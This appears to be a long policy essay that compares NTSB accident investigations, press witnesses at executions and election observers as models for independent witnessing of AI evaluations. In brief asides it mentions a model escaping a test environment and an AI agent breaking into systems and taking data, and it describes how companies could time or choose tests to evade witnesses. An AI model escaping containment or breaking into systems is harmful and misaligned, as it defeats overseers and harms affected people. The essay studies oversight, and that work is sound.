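The NTSB's rules, reproduced by FindLaw, bar anyone in a legal position and anyone who also represents claimants or insurers from taking part in an investigation. A party that breaks this rule can lose its place. Participants also sign an agreement with the NTSB that they are there to help with the safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit. Reporters don't qualify because they have no technical expertise to offer.

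The ban on lawyers can favor manufacturers over victims. A manufacturer's engineers may learn things in the working groups that later help their employer in court, even if they never intended to, while the victims' lawyers have no one in those groups.

### How the findings come out

The NTSB publishes facts as it confirms them and explains the accident only at the end of the investigation. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills the space for an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 over Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The table follows that case.

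| Stage | Date | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings near the site | January 2024 | Facts that investigators had verified |
| Preliminary report | February 2024 | Early evidence, including signs that four bolts were missing, but no finding on the cause |
| Investigative hearing | August 6–7, 2024 | Witnesses' answers to questions |
| Public docket | From August 2024 | Factual reports, interview transcripts and other evidence |
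| Board meeting | June 24, 2025 | The members' discussion and their vote on the probable cause |
| Final report | Summer 2025 | The full analysis and recommendations |

The early briefings helped the investigators as well as the public. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, asked people in Portland to look out for the missing panel, and a schoolteacher found it in his back garden.

The Board holds a hearing only when it thinks the public interest calls for one. The NTSB describes hearings as wholly fact-finding, so members hear evidence there but don't debate what it means until the Board meeting, where parties and relatives can watch but cannot speak. Members have read a draft of the report by then, so some of the arguments have probably taken place in private. But an outsider can watch the vote and then look through the docket for an interview that the final report leaves out. Readers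 of an AI company's system card have nothing like the docket to check it against.

### The sanction against Boeing

On June 25, 2024, during the investigation, Boeing invited reporters to its 737 factory near Seattle to hear how it was improving quality. Elizabeth Lund, the senior vice president responsible for quality, also talked about the blowout. Two days later the Board announced sanctions in NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), which said Boeing had "blatantly violated" the Board's rules and Boeing's signed agreement by giving reporters unreleased information and speculating about possible causes.

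The NTSB (2024) told Boeing in a letter that only NTSB staff may release investigative information before the final report, and that they must keep to verified facts. Parties to the investigation may not share opinions or analysis with anyone outside it.

In Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release of 737 MAX investigation details* (2024), Boeing said it deeply regretted that some of its comments had "overstepped the NTSB's role as the source of investigative information". It said it had meant to make clear that it was responsible for the accident and explain what it was doing in response.

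Boeing kept its status as a party but lost access to the information the investigation produced. Unlike the other parties, it also lost the right to question other participants at the August hearing. The Board said it would give details of the disclosures to the Justice Department, which was looking into whether Boeing had broken an earlier agreement that had spared it from prosecution.

These penalties were well chosen. Expelling Boeing altogether might have made it harder for the Board to get help from the people who knew how the factory worked. Losing access to the evidence was still a real disadvantage for Boeing, because it expected lawsuits.

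The rule's benefit to the public is less obvious in this case. Many people would like a company to explain its mistakes promptly, and some of what Lund said may have been accurate, but Boeing was choosing which facts reporters heard. The Board complained that Boeing had made the investigation sound like a search for the individual who had worked on the door plug. If so, the briefing might have led people to expect a report blaming one careless mechanic. When the members voted a year later, they instead blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly, and they also criticised the FAA's oversight.

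In AI testing, the company usually has more control over publication than the outside tester. Anthropic can redact METR's reports, whereas in an air accident investigation the Board could punish Boeing for publishing without permission.

### Whether the parties shape the findings

RAND, an American research institute, studied the party system at the Board's request in the late 1990s. Its *Safety in the Skies* (1999) warned of an inherent conflict of interest, because a company that helps investigate a crash is often a defendant in the resulting lawsuits. RAND thought the system could be unreliable for some complex accidents because party representatives might be serving interests other than safety. An engineer could do this without lying, by putting more effort into theories that cleared the company or by answering a question accurately without mentioning a related problem.

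RAND wanted the Board to improve its own facilities and get more help from outside experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories. It did not recommend abolishing the system.

*Fly By*, by journalists at the Arnolt Center, later raised similar doubts about the Board's independence, but it also gave a reason why the Board relies on outsiders. The Board had fewer than 100 investigators to respond to more than 1,200 aviation events a year, and its budget had stayed fairly flat since the late 1990s.

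Defenders of the party system argue that the parties' expertise is indispensable. Investigators could hire some of this expertise with a bigger budget, but an engineer who designed a part will usually know more about it than an investigator who first saw it in the wreckage. The parties can also check one another. If a manufacturer blames the crew, the pilots' union has the knowledge and the motive to object. This works less well when every party would prefer the same explanation, such as freak weather.

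The door plug case is somewhat reassuring because the Board blamed Boeing even though Boeing had been a party to the investigation. But four bolts were missing, so Boeing could say little in its defense. The case also showed how much investigators depend on a party for basic information. Two months after the accident, Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the 25 people on the team that handled door plugs. Boeing provided the names soon afterwards, but it had no record of who had removed the plug.

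AI evaluators face a more extreme form of this dependence. When METR investigated at OpenAI, no rival developer or union was present to point out if something was missing.

### Foreign investigators and the cockpit recording

When an airliner crashes abroad, the country where it came down leads the investigation. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Other countries can take part if the aircraft was registered, designed or manufactured there, or if its airline is based there. Each sends an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage and other evidence and bring advisers, including some from the manufacturer.

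A country whose citizens died in the accident can send an expert with limited rights. The expert can visit the site and receive factual information that the lead country has approved for release.

Accredited representatives may not reveal the investigation's progress without the lead country's consent, but they may comment on the draft final report. If they comment within 60 days, the lead country must either change the draft or, if the representatives wish, attach their comments. Foreign investigators can therefore put a disagreement on record, but only at the end of the investigation.

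Most countries also restrict access to cockpit recordings. American law forbids the NTSB to release the audio, according to the aviation magazine Airways. A recording may contain a pilot's last words, and crews might talk less freely if they thought their conversations could be broadcast. The Board can instead publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Technical specialists from the parties may help prepare it, because even a click needs interpreting, as it might be the sound of a particular switch.

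A transcript partly protects the crew's privacy, but it leaves out tone of voice, and the public has to trust the Board to decide what is relevant. These problems did not arise in the door plug case because the recorder had overwritten the audio from the flight before anyone switched it off.

### The Air India crash

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed into a medical college's hostel complex less than a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau led the inquiry. The FAA (2025) said the NTSB would represent the United States, where Boeing had designed and built the aircraft. British investigators had expert status, according to the UK AAIB's *AAIB Update*.

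A month later, the bureau published its 15-page *Preliminary Report* (AAIB, 2025), warning in the foreword that the information was preliminary and might change. According to the report, both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart, and one pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel. The other had said he had not. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the bureau drew no conclusions and blamed nobody.

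The bureau did not identify which pilot had asked the question, quote the exact words or publish the rest of the conversation. Others soon tried to work out the missing details. Godbole (2025) describes in *Air India crash* how they reasoned that the first officer was probably flying, so the captain would have had his hands free. Some commentators speculated that the captain had acted deliberately.

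Then Reuters cited a source familiar with American officials' early assessment, who said the recording supported the view that the captain had cut off the fuel. GDN Online's *NTSB chair says media reports on Air India crash are speculative, premature* reported both this claim and Homendy's criticism of such reports. The Indian bureau called the Western coverage irresponsible, and an Indian pilots' federation sent legal notices to Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*. But none of them could settle the argument by publishing the transcript, and no one could easily punish an anonymous source as the Board had punished Boeing.

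Leaving the exchange out might not have been better, because if it had leaked, people would have accused the bureau of a cover-up. Publishing a short transcript with exact times and the speakers' names might have reduced the guesswork, but it could also have led to harsher accusations against a dead man. Waiting to publish the words together with the technical evidence, as the American docket allows, seems fairer to the pilots, but the bureau would have had to resist a month of intense public pressure.

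A witness at an AI evaluation could cause the same trouble by repeating one striking line from a model's reasoning. Readers would want to know what came before it, and the company might refuse to publish the rest.

### What India has released since

Annex 13 asks countries to publish a final report within a year if possible. On the first anniversary of the Ahmedabad crash, the Indian government said it was still investigating and again urged the public not to speculate, according to IANS's *Ahmedabad Plane Crash* (2026). The Week's *Die another day* (2026) found that conspiracy theories were still circulating, including allegations that outsiders had influenced the bureau to shift blame from Boeing to the pilots.

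The captain's father and the pilots' federation had asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry under a retired judge. They argued that the preliminary report focused on the pilots without conclusive evidence. In July 2026, the bureau told the court that Indian rules impose an "absolute statutory prohibition" on releasing cockpit audio and leave no legal basis for a parallel investigation. Yadav reported in *Air India crash report likely in Oct* that the bureau expected to have a draft of its final report by October.

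The bureau also wanted to keep the transcript confidential. Romin Vahora, who had lost his brother, niece and aunt, asked why, in that case, it had revealed part of the conversation so soon after the crash. He wondered whether it had meant to "shift the blame onto the pilots". The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026) reported that families wanted the transcript and the raw data from the flight recorders. Vahora said that if they received only a summary, they would have no guarantee it was accurate.

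Vahora's complaint about a summary is fair, though no public evidence shows that the bureau was trying to mislead anyone. Even in the United States, he could not have demanded the audio, but he could have expected the Board to publish a transcript and factual reports, which he could have taken to his own expert.

Later that month, the government promised to give the judges the draft report in a sealed cover. It also said that investigators had run four simulation tests that one of the petitioners had requested, and that the pilots' federation could send its views to the bureau (The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026)). A sealed report might reassure the judges, but the families would still have had to wait for the findings.

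In August, *Indien* (2026), an article on the German aviation news site aero.de, reported that India was moving away from the theory that the fuel switches had malfunctioned. Ruling out a fault would not by itself show who moved the switches or why.

By mid-November 2026, the bureau had still not published its final report. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the investigation was at its "fag end" and asked for another two to three weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). Roy's *Air India crash probe nearing completion* reports that the lawyer blamed the delay on international protocols, which is plausible because the other countries are entitled to comment on the draft. The court agreed to wait two more weeks.

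### How investigators treat victims' families

The United States gives families more information but still doesn't let them investigate. Under the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act of 1996, the NTSB must, as far as it can, brief relatives before it briefs the press. It must also tell them about its public hearings and meetings and let them attend. For a major accident, it sends a family assistance specialist with the go-team.

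This is a promising model for people who have a stake in an AI evaluation but no technical role. Investigators have to explain themselves in plain language to people who care about the answer and have no contract to protect. Families don't need engineering training to ask why a repair was late or whether anyone had reported the fault before. The arrangement also risks few secrets, because families mostly hear what the press will hear soon afterwards.

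But the families have to rely on what investigators tell them. They cannot sit in on a working group to see whether a manufacturer is steering the discussion, so they are less able to check the investigation than a lay witness would be. They may also want somebody to blame, while the Board's job is to prevent another accident.

Relatives often have more influence outside the investigation than within it. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, the victims' families lobbied Congress for better pilot training and rest rules. The following year, Congress passed a law that sharply raised the flying experience required of new airline pilots. In June 2024, relatives of people killed in crashes of Boeing aircraft went to Capitol Hill for a Senate hearing and met Senator Richard Blumenthal there (photograph in Fortune, 2024). They gained influence by getting legislators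 to listen, and a lay witness to an AI test would need to do the same.

It is harder to say who should get the early briefing about an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone. A dangerous hacking ability could affect almost everybody, so there is no obvious equivalent to the relatives of crash victims. The choice is easier after an incident. Investigators could brief the companies whose systems an AI agent had broken into, and the people whose data it had taken, before the developer held a press conference.

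### A safety board for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the 2010s, modeled partly on the NTSB. He wanted independent experts to investigate serious failures of automated systems, review plans for important systems, and monitor those systems in use. METR's proposal for outside inquiries after serious AI incidents is broadly similar.

The American government has tried a version of this for computer security. In 2022 it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, also modelled on the NTSB, with members from government and private companies. In 2024 the board published a report on how Chinese hackers had got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for American officials. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. So a board that included people from the industry could still criticise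 one of its largest firms. But the board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

That board had no lay members, and the case for an AI version also rests mostly on expertise and legal powers. The NTSB can issue subpoenas and take custody of wreckage, whereas METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. An AI safety board would need a law requiring companies to preserve the models and records involved in an incident and let investigators use them.

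An AI incident board would also need to find out that an incident had happened. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a company may be the only one to know that its model escaped a test environment. California's SB 53 gives public authorities a starting point by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law does not create a board to investigate those reports or a public docket where people could read the evidence.

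## Press witnesses at executions in the United States

At most American executions, a few people with no technical role watch the procedure itself, unlike in air accident investigations. A lethal injection requires trained staff, drugs and a working intravenous line. The state agency that carries it out usually keeps its staff's names secret.

The federal government and 27 states allow capital punishment, though four of those states have suspended executions. Of the other 23, only Indiana and Wyoming do not guarantee the press a place at executions, according to the dissenting judge in *Associated Press v. Neal* (Scudder, 2026), a federal appeals court ruling on Indiana's policy. Wyoming last executed someone in 1992 and has nobody on death row.

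### How witnesses get in and what they bring out

When states moved executions from town squares into prisons in the nineteenth century, many still required some outsiders to attend. An 1835 New York law told sheriffs to invite "twelve reputable citizens". Ohio let sheriffs invite a reporter from each of the two leading newspapers "of opposite politics", which could help if people suspected either reporter of bias. Federal executions now have room for up to ten press representatives, according to *Media Coalition Presses for Access to Indiana Executions* (Ali, 2026).

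Prison officials generally choose the witnesses. When too many reporters apply, some states draw lots or reserve seats for the Associated Press and for news organisations near the scene of the crime. Tennessee asked journalists to register for the execution of Christa Pike in September 2026. John North, a Knoxville television producer who had covered her case since 1995, registered and became one of seven journalists there, he told Columbia Journalism Review for *When the Blinds Dropped* (2026). He had no medical role, but he knew the case far better than a randomly chosen citizen would have.

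Prisons usually ban press witnesses from bringing phones, cameras and recorders but allow them paper and a pen or pencil. At Joseph Wood's execution in Arizona in 2014, one reporter made a mark in his notebook for every gasp and counted 640 over nearly two hours. Witnesses could not count the drug doses from the witness room, and he learned only later that the executioner had given Wood 15 doses of a drug intended to kill him with one.

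The few reporters who get in often work as a pool, sharing what they saw with those who weren't admitted. They typically go straight to a press room and read out times and last words from their notes. The other reporters can then compare the accounts and ask about gaps. After Tennessee executed Byron Black in August 2025, seven reporters gave similar accounts, and all of them concluded that he had been in distress. All seven are unlikely to have misheard the same thing, but they watched through the same window and so had much the same view.

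States differ in how much they let witnesses see.

| State and period | Places for citizens and press | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| California, under a 1996 prison rule | 12 official witnesses and 17 journalists | The prisoner after staff have inserted the lines and left |
| California, after a 2002 ruling | The same | Everything from the prisoner's entry to the declaration of death |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Seven journalists at Pike's attempted execution | Last words and the first five minutes of the drugs, but not the insertion of the lines or the doctor's final check |
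| Indiana, 2026 | None, unless the prisoner invites them | Everything or nothing, depending on the invitation |

### The right to watch from the start

The California rule took effect with the state's first lethal injection, of William Bonin. When officials opened the curtain, Bonin lay still and seemed asleep or sedated, although nobody had given him a sedative. Staff had struggled to insert the lines, but the witnesses had to rely on prison officials to tell them about it. An AI company could create the same problem by inviting a witness only after staff had chosen a version of the model and set up the test.

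Journalists and a free-speech group sued. As the court rulings changed, witnesses saw one complete execution and then only the last four minutes of each of the next four, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court recognizes public right to witness executions* (2002).

Judge Fisher (2002), in *California First Amendment Coalition v. Woodford*, then held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, gives the public a right to watch executions from the moment the prisoner enters the chamber. He applied a two-part test that the Supreme Court had developed for criminal trials, based on whether the press and public have traditionally been able to attend and whether their presence helps the process work properly.

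Fisher wrote that California's witnesses had traditionally watched hangings from the moment the prisoner climbed the gallows, and gas executions from the moment the prisoner entered the chamber. The state argued that an execution by injection starts only when the lethal drugs flow. Fisher replied that officials had made up this definition.

On the second part, he reasoned that the public cannot decide whether lethal injection is humane without reliable information about the early steps, which are invasive and can go wrong. If witnesses cannot see those steps, the public has to rely on the officials responsible for them. A warden's memo gave him good reason for concern, because the warden wanted his staff to be "perceived as using only the minimal amount of force necessary" while admitting that they might need a great deal of force.

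The right has limits. Because executions take place inside prisons, Fisher asked only whether the rule was a reasonable or an exaggerated response to a legitimate concern. The prison said that witnesses might identify staff and expose them to revenge. The judges accepted that staff safety mattered, but the prison had no evidence that anyone had ever threatened an execution team member, and surgical masks would have hidden the staff's faces. A prison with better evidence might win a similar case. The ruling also gives reporters no more access than the public has, and it covers only what happens in the chamber, so witnesses cannot use it to learn where the drugs came from.

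The ruling binds federal courts only in nine western states. In 2012 Judge Reinhardt reaffirmed it for the same appeals court in a case from Idaho, but Tennessee is outside the court's territory, and the same question is still in dispute there. A Tennessee trial judge sided with the press in January 2026, but the state's Supreme Court blocked her order. WGAU's *Media outlets argue for expanded witness access to Tennessee executions* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the state said at a hearing in December that witnesses should see only the drugs or electric shocks being given. That would exclude the insertion of the intravenous line, which Tennessee hides behind blinds. Pike's lawyers say staff failed several times to get a working line into her arms. She survived two doses of the drug, and Tennessee has halted executions while it finds out why.

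### Indiana's exclusion of reporters

Indiana admits prison staff, two doctors, clergy, up to eight relatives of the victim and up to five people the prisoner invites to executions. Reporters who are not invited wait in an area outside the prison, according to Indiana Public Media's *Federal appeals court rejects Indiana media bid to witness executions* (2026). Casey Smith of the *Indiana Capital Chronicle* watched Joseph Corcoran's execution in December 2024 only because Corcoran gave Smith one of his five places, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Five news outlets file lawsuit to open executions to press*. At the next two executions, the press learned the time of death and the prisoner's last words from a note that an official left in a box outside.

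The Associated Press, the *Capital Chronicle* and other news organisations sued in May 2025. A judge refused to let reporters in while the case continued, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025), whose lawyers represented the news organisations. In June 2026 the appeals court upheld that refusal by two votes to one.

Judge Scudder, writing for the majority, doubted that the test for trials applied to executions, since the court case is over by then. Even if it did, he thought the press would fail the first part of the test. States had been passing laws to keep the general public out since the 1830s, and inviting a dozen witnesses did not make an execution open to the public. Fisher had treated such witnesses as representatives of the public, whereas Scudder looked for a tradition of admitting anyone who wanted to attend.

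Scudder called the point that scrutiny might make executions more humane "fair and compelling." But he also saw merit in Indiana's argument that having strangers watch could offend a dying prisoner's dignity, and he left that part of the test undecided. He rejected a separate claim that Indiana discriminates against the press, because other members of the public also need an invitation.

Judge Jackson-Akiwumi's dissent is more persuasive on why a reporter should attend. An executed prisoner cannot complain afterward about how the prison treated them, as a prisoner serving a sentence can. Indiana says that its execution of Benjamin Ritchie in May 2025 went properly, while his lawyers, who watched, say it was botched. Both sides have an interest in their version, and no reporter attended. A reporter might not have been able to tell whether Ritchie suffered, but could at least have described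 how he moved and when. The two appeals courts now disagree, which makes the Supreme Court more likely to take up the question eventually.

### Clayton Lockett and the lowered blinds

On April 29, 2014, Oklahoma set out to execute Clayton Lockett with three drugs, starting with midazolam, which the state had never used in an execution. Staff spent nearly an hour looking for a usable vein before they raised the blinds. Reporters then watched a doctor declare Lockett unconscious. A few minutes later they saw him move and heard him speak, and officials lowered the blinds. He died 43 minutes after the first drug began to flow.

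That night, the state's prisons director, Robert Patton, told reporters that a vein had failed and that Lockett had apparently died of a heart attack. The reporters could say that Lockett had moved and spoken after the doctor declared him unconscious. But they could not check Patton's explanation, and the blinds had hidden more than 20 minutes of what happened.

Oklahoma's Department of Public Safety investigated and published its findings that September. The line in Lockett's groin had failed, and staff had not noticed because a sheet covered it. The state's autopsy found that the drugs, not a heart attack, had killed him. The inquiry corrected part of the official account and explained why the execution had gone wrong, which the witnesses could not have done even with the blinds up.

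The investigation did not settle how much Lockett had felt. His blood contained more midazolam than an average person would need to become unconscious, yet witnesses had heard him speak. The investigators also worked for the state government that had carried out the execution, although they reported findings that embarrassed it.

### Kenneth Smith and the meaning of movement

In January 2024, Kenneth Smith became the first person executed with nitrogen gas, which kills by replacing the oxygen a prisoner breathes. Alabama had told the courts that he would lose consciousness within seconds. Kim Chandler, a reporter for the Associated Press, described him shaking and pulling against his straps for about two minutes and then taking a series of deep breaths. Alabama's attorney general called the execution "textbook", and the state's prisons commissioner, John Hamm, said that Smith seemed to have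 held his breath and that nothing out of the ordinary had happened.

Both sides agreed that Smith had moved but disagreed about what the movement meant. A reporter watching through a window could time the movement but could not tell whether Smith was consciously struggling or moving involuntarily.

Better evidence came from a challenge by another prisoner, Jeffery Lee, which led to the country's first full court trial over nitrogen executions in April 2026. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Appendix to Emergency Application* (2026) reproduces the trial judge's opinion. She heard four experts and seven other witnesses, and the exhibits included news articles about earlier nitrogen executions. Shortly before the trial, the state disclosed that sensors used in those executions had stored the prisoners' pulse and blood oxygen readings. Such readings may be better evidence of when a prisoner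 lost consciousness than a reporter's observations.

The state's expert thought that prisoners became unconscious within 60 to 75 seconds, while one of Lee's experts estimated three to seven minutes for four earlier executions. The judge found that a prisoner would consciously experience severe "air hunger", a desperate need to breathe, for about one to three minutes. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Lee v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2026), she also accepted autopsy evidence that four prisoners' lungs had suddenly filled with fluid, a sign of extreme distress.

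These findings fit Chandler's account better than they fit Alabama's prediction of unconsciousness within seconds. But they concern the method in general, and nobody can say exactly when Smith lost consciousness.

### Whether witnesses changed policy or opinion

The judge at Lee's trial at first ruled nitrogen execution constitutional. The appeals court accepted her facts but reversed her conclusion, and she then barred Alabama from using nitrogen on Lee (Chandler, *Judge bars Alabama nitrogen gas execution, says method is unconstitutionally cruel*, 2026). The Supreme Court refused Alabama's request to use nitrogen (Chandler, *Supreme Court nixes Alabama request for nitrogen execution*, 2026). Alabama executed Lee by lethal injection instead, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Alabama Executes Jeffery Lee Despite Jury Vote for Life*.

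Press accounts probably contributed to this legal defeat, but they had not been enough alone. When Demetrius Frazier challenged nitrogen execution in 2025, the same judge discussed reporters' observations of an earlier one, and Alabama still executed him with nitrogen. The later case had a full trial, with medical experts and autopsy findings.

In Oklahoma, the inquiry into Lockett's death recommended keeping the site of the intravenous line visible to staff. The state's new rules also cut the number of press seats from 12 to five. News organisations, including the *Guardian*, sued for the right to see the whole procedure, but a federal judge dismissed the case. It is hard to know how much the witnesses did to bring about the inquiry, since officials could hardly have concealed that the execution had gone wrong. The same is true of Tennessee's decision to halt executions after Pike survived.

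There is little sign that witnesses' accounts changed public opinion. Gallup found that 60% of Americans supported the death penalty for murderers in October 2013 and 63% a year later, after Lockett's execution. Support was 53% in both 2023 and 2024, before and after Smith's execution. These polls cannot isolate the effect of a single execution, and someone may think the state botched one and still support the punishment. But they suggest that even vivid, widely reported accounts rarely change many people's minds about the death penalty.

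Witnesses may also lend legitimacy to what they watch. Fisher and Jackson-Akiwumi both counted greater public confidence as a benefit of access. An opponent of the death penalty could reasonably see it as a drawback, because the presence of reporters and respectable citizens can make an execution look fair and orderly even though none of them can stop it. Reporters have embarrassed prisons often enough that officials cannot count on this effect. The risk is greater when officials control what witnesses see, as they did at Bonin's execution, where an honest witness could describe only a man who seemed to be asleep.

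## Election observers and the measured effect of being watched

The effect of witnesses is easier to measure at elections than at executions, where nobody can see how the same execution would have gone without them. A country votes at thousands of polling stations on the same day, and observers can reach only some of them, so researchers can compare the stations observers visited with the ones they didn't.

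International organisations and local civic groups send observers to watch the voting or counting and report what they see. The observers are usually not allowed to intervene. Much of the work needs little technical skill. In Ghana, observers of voter registration used a one-page checklist to record, for example, whether the centre was open, whether there had been any violence and whether staff had registered anyone who seemed too young.

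### Armenia's 2003 election

In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde (2011) studied the election in which Armenia's president, Robert Kocharian, sought re-election. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent 233 observers to the first round. At more than 10% of the polling stations they visited, they saw significant irregularities, including stuffed ballot boxes and people voting more than once.

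The OSCE told each team which polling stations to visit. Its staff had picked the stations arbitrarily from the full list, aiming only to cover the whole country and keep the teams from overlapping, which made this close to a randomized experiment. Observers who choose their own stations often go to places that are convenient or look suspicious, and either habit would bias the comparison.

Across 1,764 polling stations, Kocharian averaged about 54% of the vote at those without observers and about 48% at those with them. His official total was 49.48%, just short of the majority he needed to win outright, so the observers may have caused the runoff, which he won. In the runoff, the gap between observed and unobserved stations shrank to 2 percentage points. But he still did about 4 points worse at stations that observers had visited only in the first round, perhaps because officials there expected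 the observers to come back.

Observers weren't assigned to stations fully at random. They reached about 70% of stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only about a quarter in the region of Shirak, so some of the gap could reflect where Kocharian was popular. Hyde's estimate barely changed when she controlled for whether a station was urban or near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed region Kocharian came from. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* also raises the possibility that the gap might be an indirect effect of the observers' presence rather than a sign of fraud. For example, some people may have felt safer voting for the opposition with a foreigner in the room.

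The comparison also cannot show whether the fraud moved to other polling stations. If officials took their fake ballots from an observed station to a nearby unobserved one, Kocharian's share would fall at the first and rise at the second. The observers would seem to have reduced fraud even though the total number of fake votes had not changed.

### Where the irregularities went in Ghana

Before Ghana's 2008 election, the Electoral Commission expected to register 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. Some people had lost their cards and registered again by mistake. The parties also had a reason to pad the register, because extra votes attract attention if they push the total above the number of registered voters. Parties drove people to registration centres, and the two main parties accused each other of bringing supporters to register illegally.

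For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln ran an experiment with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups. They randomly assigned 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas, the small districts that make up a constituency, for unannounced visits. The experiment covered 868 electoral areas.

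The register had grown by about 26% in the average area since 2004. Within constituencies with observers, growth was 3.5 percentage points lower in the areas chosen for a visit. But each chosen area raised growth in areas within five kilometres by about 2.7 points. This is consistent with party agents driving their passengers to the next centre when they found an observer at the first.

The table compares areas in constituencies that had observers with areas in constituencies that had none.

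| Was the area chosen for a visit? | Chosen areas within 5 km | Growth in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 7.6 points lower |
| Yes | One | 5.9 points lower |
| No | None | 4.1 points lower |
| No | One | 1.4 points lower |

Even in unobserved areas with an observed neighbour, registration grew slightly less than in areas of constituencies without observers, so the observers seem to have prevented more registrations than they displaced. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the 13 observed constituencies would have had 4,600 more registrations without observers. This estimate depends on the constituency-wide drop of 4.1 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true drop was smaller, displacement cancelled out more of the benefit.

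Observers might have slowed the growth in registration without reducing fraud, by putting off genuine voters or making officials stricter. In a later survey, about 60% of officials who said an observer had come reported that people had to show identification to register, compared with 56% of those who said none had. This small difference counts against stricter officials as the explanation, but many of those surveyed had not worked at the registration itself and may not have known what happened there.

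### Fraud and intimidation on election day

At Ghana's next election, in 2012, each observer stayed at one polling station from opening until the end of the count. Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, sampled 2,310 stations in 60 constituencies. They randomly assigned observers to 30%, 50% or 80% of the sampled stations in each constituency to see what happened at the remaining stations as the number of observers rose.

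Observers cut the share of polling stations with reported intimidation by about 7 percentage points. They also cut turnout by 4.5 points, probably by reducing fake votes. About 4% of stations recorded a turnout above 100%, and an observer placed at random shouldn't affect how many genuine voters turn up, since Ghanaians can vote only at the station where they are registered.

Some of the intimidation seems to have moved to stations without observers. In closely contested constituencies, intimidation at unobserved stations was 24 points more common when half the sampled stations had observers than when 30% did, and 10 points more common when 80% did. If parties were simply sending their enforcers wherever there was no observer, more observers should have led to more displacement, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. In constituencies that one party dominated, intimidation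 at unobserved stations fell by 11 to 12 points as the number of observers rose.

The evidence that fraud moved is weaker. EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a short summary of the research, calls the displacement in party strongholds "very large", but Asunka and colleagues describe their own displacement results as statistically weak.

The researchers also measured intimidation differently at observed and unobserved stations. Observers reported it at the stations they watched. At unobserved stations, researchers later interviewed party agents and polling officials and counted intimidation only if both people they asked agreed. This difference could distort the 7-point figure, but not the evidence of displacement, which compares unobserved stations with one another.

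According to a research summary on Grantome, the devices that checked voters' identities were more than twice as likely to fail at polling stations without observers, and these failures went along with more fraud. Presumably the people operating the devices behaved differently when observers were present.

An AI company has fewer places to hide misconduct than a political party does across thousands of polling stations. But it could still schedule its most awkward tests for days when no witness is due, or run a test privately and invite the witness once it knows the result.

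### Manipulation that observers miss

Cheating can also move to an earlier stage of an election. After the OSCE condemned Armenia's 2003 election, Kocharian and his allies changed their methods. Before the 2007 parliamentary election, they encouraged biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*. Pro-government parties won, and the observers gave the election a passing grade.

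The magazine was summarising research by the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno, who examined 944 elections worldwide between 1990 and 2007. They found that countries with high-quality election monitoring tended to see later declines in the rule of law, media freedom and the performance of the civil service. They think that governments under observation switch to methods that observers are less likely to criticise, and that these do more harm. For example, a government that takes control of newspapers instead of stuffing ballot boxes can benefit for years rather than in a single election.

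This is a correlation. Observers often go to countries whose elections are already in doubt, and some of these countries might have declined anyway. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* suggests that cross-country studies may reach more negative conclusions than single-country studies because ordinary observer missions don't choose polling stations at random and seldom measure their own effect.

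The two kinds of finding are compatible, since observers could reduce ballot stuffing at the stations they visit while the government takes over the television channels. Simpser and Donno still think observation is worthwhile, partly because it discourages governments from going back to ballot stuffing. They also propose publicly rating leaders' democratic records, which might affect the leaders' careers after office.

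An AI company could likewise move the manipulation to an earlier stage, by choosing tests that its model was likely to pass.

### What Tunisians believed

Whether observers make people trust an election is a separate question from whether they make it more trustworthy. For *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility* (2017), Bush and Prather surveyed about 1,000 Tunisians in the week after the October 2014 parliamentary election. Unlike the surveys around the Bikini tests, this one included an experiment, in which interviewers rolled dice to decide whether to tell each person that observers had praised the election, that they had criticised it, or nothing about them.

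Both messages were true. Observers had praised the election overall, including its legal basis, but also reported misuse of campaign money and allegations of vote buying. On a credibility scale from 1 to 4, people who heard the praise rated the election about 0.1 points higher than people who heard the criticism. Neither group differed significantly from those who heard nothing. Whether someone's party had won mattered far more. People who had voted for the winning party, Nidaa Tounes, rated the election about 0.5 points higher than everyone else.

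The criticism mainly affected supporters of Ennahda, the largest losing party, who then found the election considerably less credible. Praise didn't reassure them. They may have been unsure about the election and taken the criticism as useful evidence, or they may have been more willing to believe bad news about an election they had lost. Similarly, a critical witness could confirm the suspicions of people who already distrust an AI company, while a satisfied witness might persuade hardly anyone.

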